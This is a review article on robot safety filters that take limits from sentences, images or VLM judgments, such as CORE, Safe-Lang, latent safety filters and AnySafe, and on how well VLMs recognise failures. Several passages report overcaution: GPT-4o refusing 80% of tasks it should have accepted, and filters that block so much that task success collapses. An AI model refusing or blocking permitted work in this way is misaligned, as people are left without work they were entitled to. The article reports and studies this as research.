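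The VLM, Google's Gemma 3, describes each rule with an object and one of four relations: on, near, around or between. "Around" a wet floor sign marks the floor near the sign as unsafe. "Between" traffic cones marks the whole area the cones enclose. This relation could also represent the bare floor inside a ring of caution tape, which Safe-Lang covers only because its boxes are loose. A segmentation model then finds the objects in the image. For each patch of floor, CORE counts the safe and unsafe observations and treats the patch as safe if at least half are safe. Later images can therefore override a false detection, whereas in Safe-Lang it stays in F.

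Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In half of the 60 runs, the planner's route led somewhere unsafe, such as an area behind a line of cones or a spot too close to a forklift. In the other half, the route was safe and the filter was supposed to leave it unchanged. CORE succeeded in 95% of all runs and 93% of the unsafe ones. On a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, it succeeded in 87% of 30 runs, and most failures came from placing a hazard wrongly or misdetecting an object.

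CORE has a probabilistic guarantee that at least 90% of trajectories will be safe. This depends on how often the VLM detects hazards, a rate estimated from 100 images of CORE's own test scenes, so the guarantee may not hold in a different building. CORE also has a timing problem similar to Safe-Lang's. The VLM takes about 4.4 seconds per answer, and in some failed runs it recognised the hazard too late.

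Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* that CORE ignores the robot's task. A robot arm can safely pass over a laptop while carrying a toy cube, but not while carrying coffee. They give the VLM the task as well as the image. They also found that newer models are better at this kind of reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o refused 80% of the tasks it should have accepted, while GPT-6 refused none of them.

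Neither of these two papers tests Safe-Lang. Ravichandran and colleagues compare CORE with a version called "No Context", in which a language model writes the rules before the drive without seeing the place. "No Context" succeeded in 55% of all runs but only 17% of unsafe runs. They liken it to earlier work with rules fixed in advance, and cite Santos and colleagues as an example. The comparison is unfair to Safe-Lang because the robot's owner can see the room and speak during the drive.

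Their "Oracle" version is a closer match, because it receives the correct rules in words. It succeeded in 98% of runs, slightly more often than CORE. So in these scenes, a person who names the right hazards is at least as good a source of rules as the VLM, provided the robot can locate what the person names. The scenes favour the VLM, since cones and warning signs are meant to be understood by strangers. The VLM couldn't infer from a camera image that the owner of an ordinary-looking rug doesn't want wheels on it.

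## Where does it fit in Bajcsy's research on robot safety?

Bajcsy's doctoral research was about robots that predict what people will do. A robot might predict that a pedestrian will keep walking and plan to pass close behind, which is dangerous if the pedestrian stops. In *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2021) described her goal as "introspective robots" that can judge when to trust their learned models of people. For her thesis, she developed monitors that estimate how far a robot can rely on such a model while it is running. She already named safety beyond collision avoidance as a long-term aim.

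Bajcsy had also worked on robots that learn their objectives from people's physical corrections, in papers from 2017 and 2018 listed by her Intent Lab. A robot weighs an objective against other goals, whereas the language method turns each sentence into a limit that the robot must never break.

Bajcsy and Fisac's 2024 position paper separates a person's values, which belong in an AI's objective, from their needs, which should be hard constraints because violating them could cause unacceptable and often irreparable harm. By that definition, keeping wheels off a rug is arguably a value. Santos and colleagues treat it as a need, so their filter would keep the robot off the rug as strictly as it would keep it away from a staircase.

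In the position paper, Bajcsy and Fisac mainly argue that nobody can judge an AI's output without considering how people respond to it over time. Suppose a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and it recommends getting a bowl. This advice becomes dangerous if the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter for such interactions, which would change the advice beforehand to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The filter would have to keep the person safe whatever they might conceivably do, much as a robot's filter allows for the worst disturbance.

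They argue that control theory offers rigorous guarantees but depends on hand-written descriptions of the world, while generative AI offers general descriptions but no mature way to analyse what follows from its outputs. The language paper, from the same year, combines the two in a simple setting. OWLv2 connects words to places, and reachability analysis keeps the robot away from those places. The language paper doesn't model how the owner reacts to the robot, so it covers only part of what the position paper proposes.

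In 2025, the National Science Foundation awarded Bajcsy a five-year CAREER grant for research on safety "beyond collision-avoidance" in homes, city streets and hospitals. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon, reports that the project includes a "robotics red-teaming challenge", in which college students will design robot safety algorithms and try to break them. Bajcsy's examples of what robots should learn include steadying a hot drink while moving quickly and asking for help when confused. The abstract of Bajcsy's August 2025 talk, *Towards Open World Robot Safety*, lists areas roped off by caution tape and pulling objects gently from clutter so that nothing falls.

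Users leave some safety limits unstated. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), which Bajcsy co-wrote, gives the example of a robot told to clean the kitchen. The user expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia, but probably won't say so.

### From forbidden places to forbidden events

Spilling is harder to forbid than driving over a rug, because no area on a floor map corresponds to a spill. To describe a spill in the usual way, engineers would need state variables for a bag's shape and the position of every sweet in it, and equations for how they all move when a robot arm pulls the bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, avoid this by computing the safety filter inside a world model, and call the result a latent safety filter.

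The world model contains an encoder, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state z. A second network predicts the next z from the current one and the robot's action. Both learn from recordings of the robot, so nobody has to write equations for the bag. People then label the images in which something has visibly gone wrong, and a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z) that is negative for those images and positive for the others. It replaces g, the distance to the rug, and the update becomes:

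new V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and [max over a, of old V at the next z that the model predicts]

Unlike the formula for the rug, this one has no opponent choosing the worst disturbance. z is also far too large for a grid, with 98,304 numbers for the physical arm compared with three for the rug robot. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate V by trial and error. The trials take place in the world model's predictions, so the physical arm doesn't have to spill anything more during this training.

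The filter can act before a failure is visible. In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In an unsafe sequence of 28 steps, the classifier flagged the failure only at the end, when the red blocks had fallen. V already indicated danger at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, a red block fell 36% of the time without the filter and 20% of the time with it.

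Nakamura and colleagues then had a physical arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained one controller to grasp the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a controller that had learned a good grasp. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the world model mispredicted how these bags would move.

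The method has no formal guarantee in practice, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong. Training the world model also requires examples of failure, so someone has to spill sweets deliberately to collect them.

Later studies examined these weaknesses. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show that a wrong world model can make the filter overconfident, for instance on a surface more slippery than any in training. They make the filter more cautious when the model's predictions differ from observations. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study the opposite error. If a filter can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one, it has to reject both to reject the unsafe one. Bajcsy's own work with Kim and Nakamura, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety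 Constraints?* (2025), shows that a filter can learn unsafe behaviour when z lacks the information that defines the failure, as when a camera image doesn't reveal that a pan is hot.

### Showing the robot what must not happen

A latent filter trained to prevent spills prevents only spills, and a new limit requires a new V. Santos and colleagues solved the same problem for floor maps by recomputing V during the drive, but training a latent filter's neural network takes too long for that. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, including Bajcsy, 2025; presented at ICRA 2026) instead describes one filter trained in advance for many possible limits. The user chooses a limit by supplying an image of the unwanted outcome.

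The encoder turns the user's image into a latent state z_c. The filter compares this with z, the latent state of the current situation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Comparing z and z_c directly worked badly because the results didn't match what people regard as similar failures. The researchers therefore trained another network, called a projector, to extract the features that matter. For a task in which an arm sweeps objects across a table, they labelled the objects' positions in 300 recordings, and the projector learned to give a high similarity to images with objects in nearby positions.

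They used conformal calibration to decide how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. They collected pairs of images that should count as the same failure, kept them out of training and measured the similarity of each pair. Suppose there are 99 pairs and the filter should recognise at least 90% of true failures. The researchers would rank the pairs from most to least similar and use the similarity of the 90th as the threshold. A new pair showing the same failure will reach that threshold with a probability of at least 90%, provided it comes from the same kind of situation as the calibration pairs. For 99%, they would use the 99th pair, which is the least similar. More situations would then count as failures, and the robot would keep further away.

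The image a user will supply isn't known during training, so Agrawal and colleagues pick random images from the world model's recordings and treat each as the forbidden outcome. A single network learns V for all of them, with z_c as an extra input. When a user supplies an image, the robot only has to encode it.

Agrawal and colleagues tested their adaptable filter in simulation on a small car seen from above. An image of the car in a given position made the area within half a metre of that position off limits. They started the car in 250 states from which a perfect controller could stay safe. Their filter kept it safe in 92.4% of cases, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed area. That is a difference of about four starting states, so the two performed about equally well. However, the adaptable filter mistook 8% of unsafe states for safe ones, compared with 4% for the fixed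 filter. Without the projector, the figure was 48%.

Calibration also worked as intended. When the researchers raised the failure radius in the calibration pairs from 0.3 to 0.5 m, without retraining, the car's average closest approach rose from 0.38 to 0.57 m.

In the physical test, a person steered a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The image showed chocolates in a place where they must not end up. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards such places and replayed them with the filter on. The chocolates came too close in less than 2% of the recorded states. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse. When the forbidden place lay between two of those regions, only the adaptable filter detected it.

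Both tests still concern location, either the car's or the chocolates'. In principle a user could forbid a spill in the same way, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test this. Their method also assumes that the user's image resembles one the world model was trained on, so an owner couldn't use it to protect a vase if the training recordings contained no broken vase.

### A sentence compared with an image

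| | Santos and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | A sentence | An image of the unwanted outcome |
| The user can forbid | Floor around an object that OWLv2 can find | Outcomes like those in the training images |
| Needed beforehand | A map and equations of motion | Recordings of the robot at work, partly labelled |
| When a limit is added | The robot recomputes V | The robot encodes the image |
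| Guarantee | The robot stays out of F, if the stated conditions hold | The threshold catches a stated share of true failures |

The two guarantees complement each other. Santos and colleagues have a guarantee for V but not for F. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate what counts as a failure, but they use a network to approximate V and have no guarantee for the result. They apply the calibrated threshold to this approximation and assume that the network's errors are small.

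An image can also be more ambiguous than a sentence. A photograph of coffee spilled beside a vase doesn't show whether the user objects to the spill or to where the vase stands. The projector's training resolves this ambiguity in advance by determining which features count. An image works better when a place is hard to describe, such as a particular patch of a bare table.

### One filter for many sentences

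Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), at Washington University in St. Louis, built on the latent filters from Bajcsy's lab in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. They tried to make a filter that takes constraints as sentences and needs no recomputation. Its inputs are camera images, the arm's position readings and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". The vision-language part of π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, turns these inputs into one list of numbers, from which a network estimates V.

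They tested it in simulation with 50 scenes per task. For wiping, success means the average share of dirt removed.

| Task | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

The arm collided less often but also got much less done, especially when wiping. Weak vision explains only some of this. When the researchers gave the filter the objects' exact positions instead of images, collisions fell to 48% in the wiping task but stayed at 46% in the other, so V must also have been inaccurate.

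The filter responded to the sentence. When the controller steered the arm towards an object while placing blocks, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the sentence named it as an obstacle and in 74% if it didn't. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so naming an object made little difference. OWLv2 has the advantage here because it can search for a new object without anyone retraining the safety filter.

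### Can current models recognise a failure?

To train a filter for any sentence, researchers need a way to decide whether each image violates it. Tabbara and colleagues used exact positions from the simulator, which aren't available in a real kitchen. They also tested whether eleven VLMs could make this decision on 500 images, half of which showed a failure.

The best model overall, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and correctly passed 95.2% of the harmless images. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% of the failures but raised false alarms on 64.4% of the harmless images. Two models never reported a failure. The task was difficult because any disturbance of the named object counted as a failure, and each model saw only one image, which might not show enough evidence that the arm had nudged a bottle slightly.

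Newer models are better at some of the judgments involved. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about how objects are arranged after something has moved. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of the questions about whether objects lie within a given distance, while people correctly answered 71.3%. Such distances matter when a robot must keep clear of something. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

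Consistency remains a problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, so error rates on ordinary images may be lower. But a robot has to interpret new images throughout a drive, and a model that usually recognises the caution tape could still miss it when the robot needs to avoid it.

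Some of the remaining errors concern things that an image doesn't show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. It attributes 53% to errors in perception and 41% to errors in inferring something hidden, such as a past event or a person's motive. Better perception alone would not correct the second kind of error.
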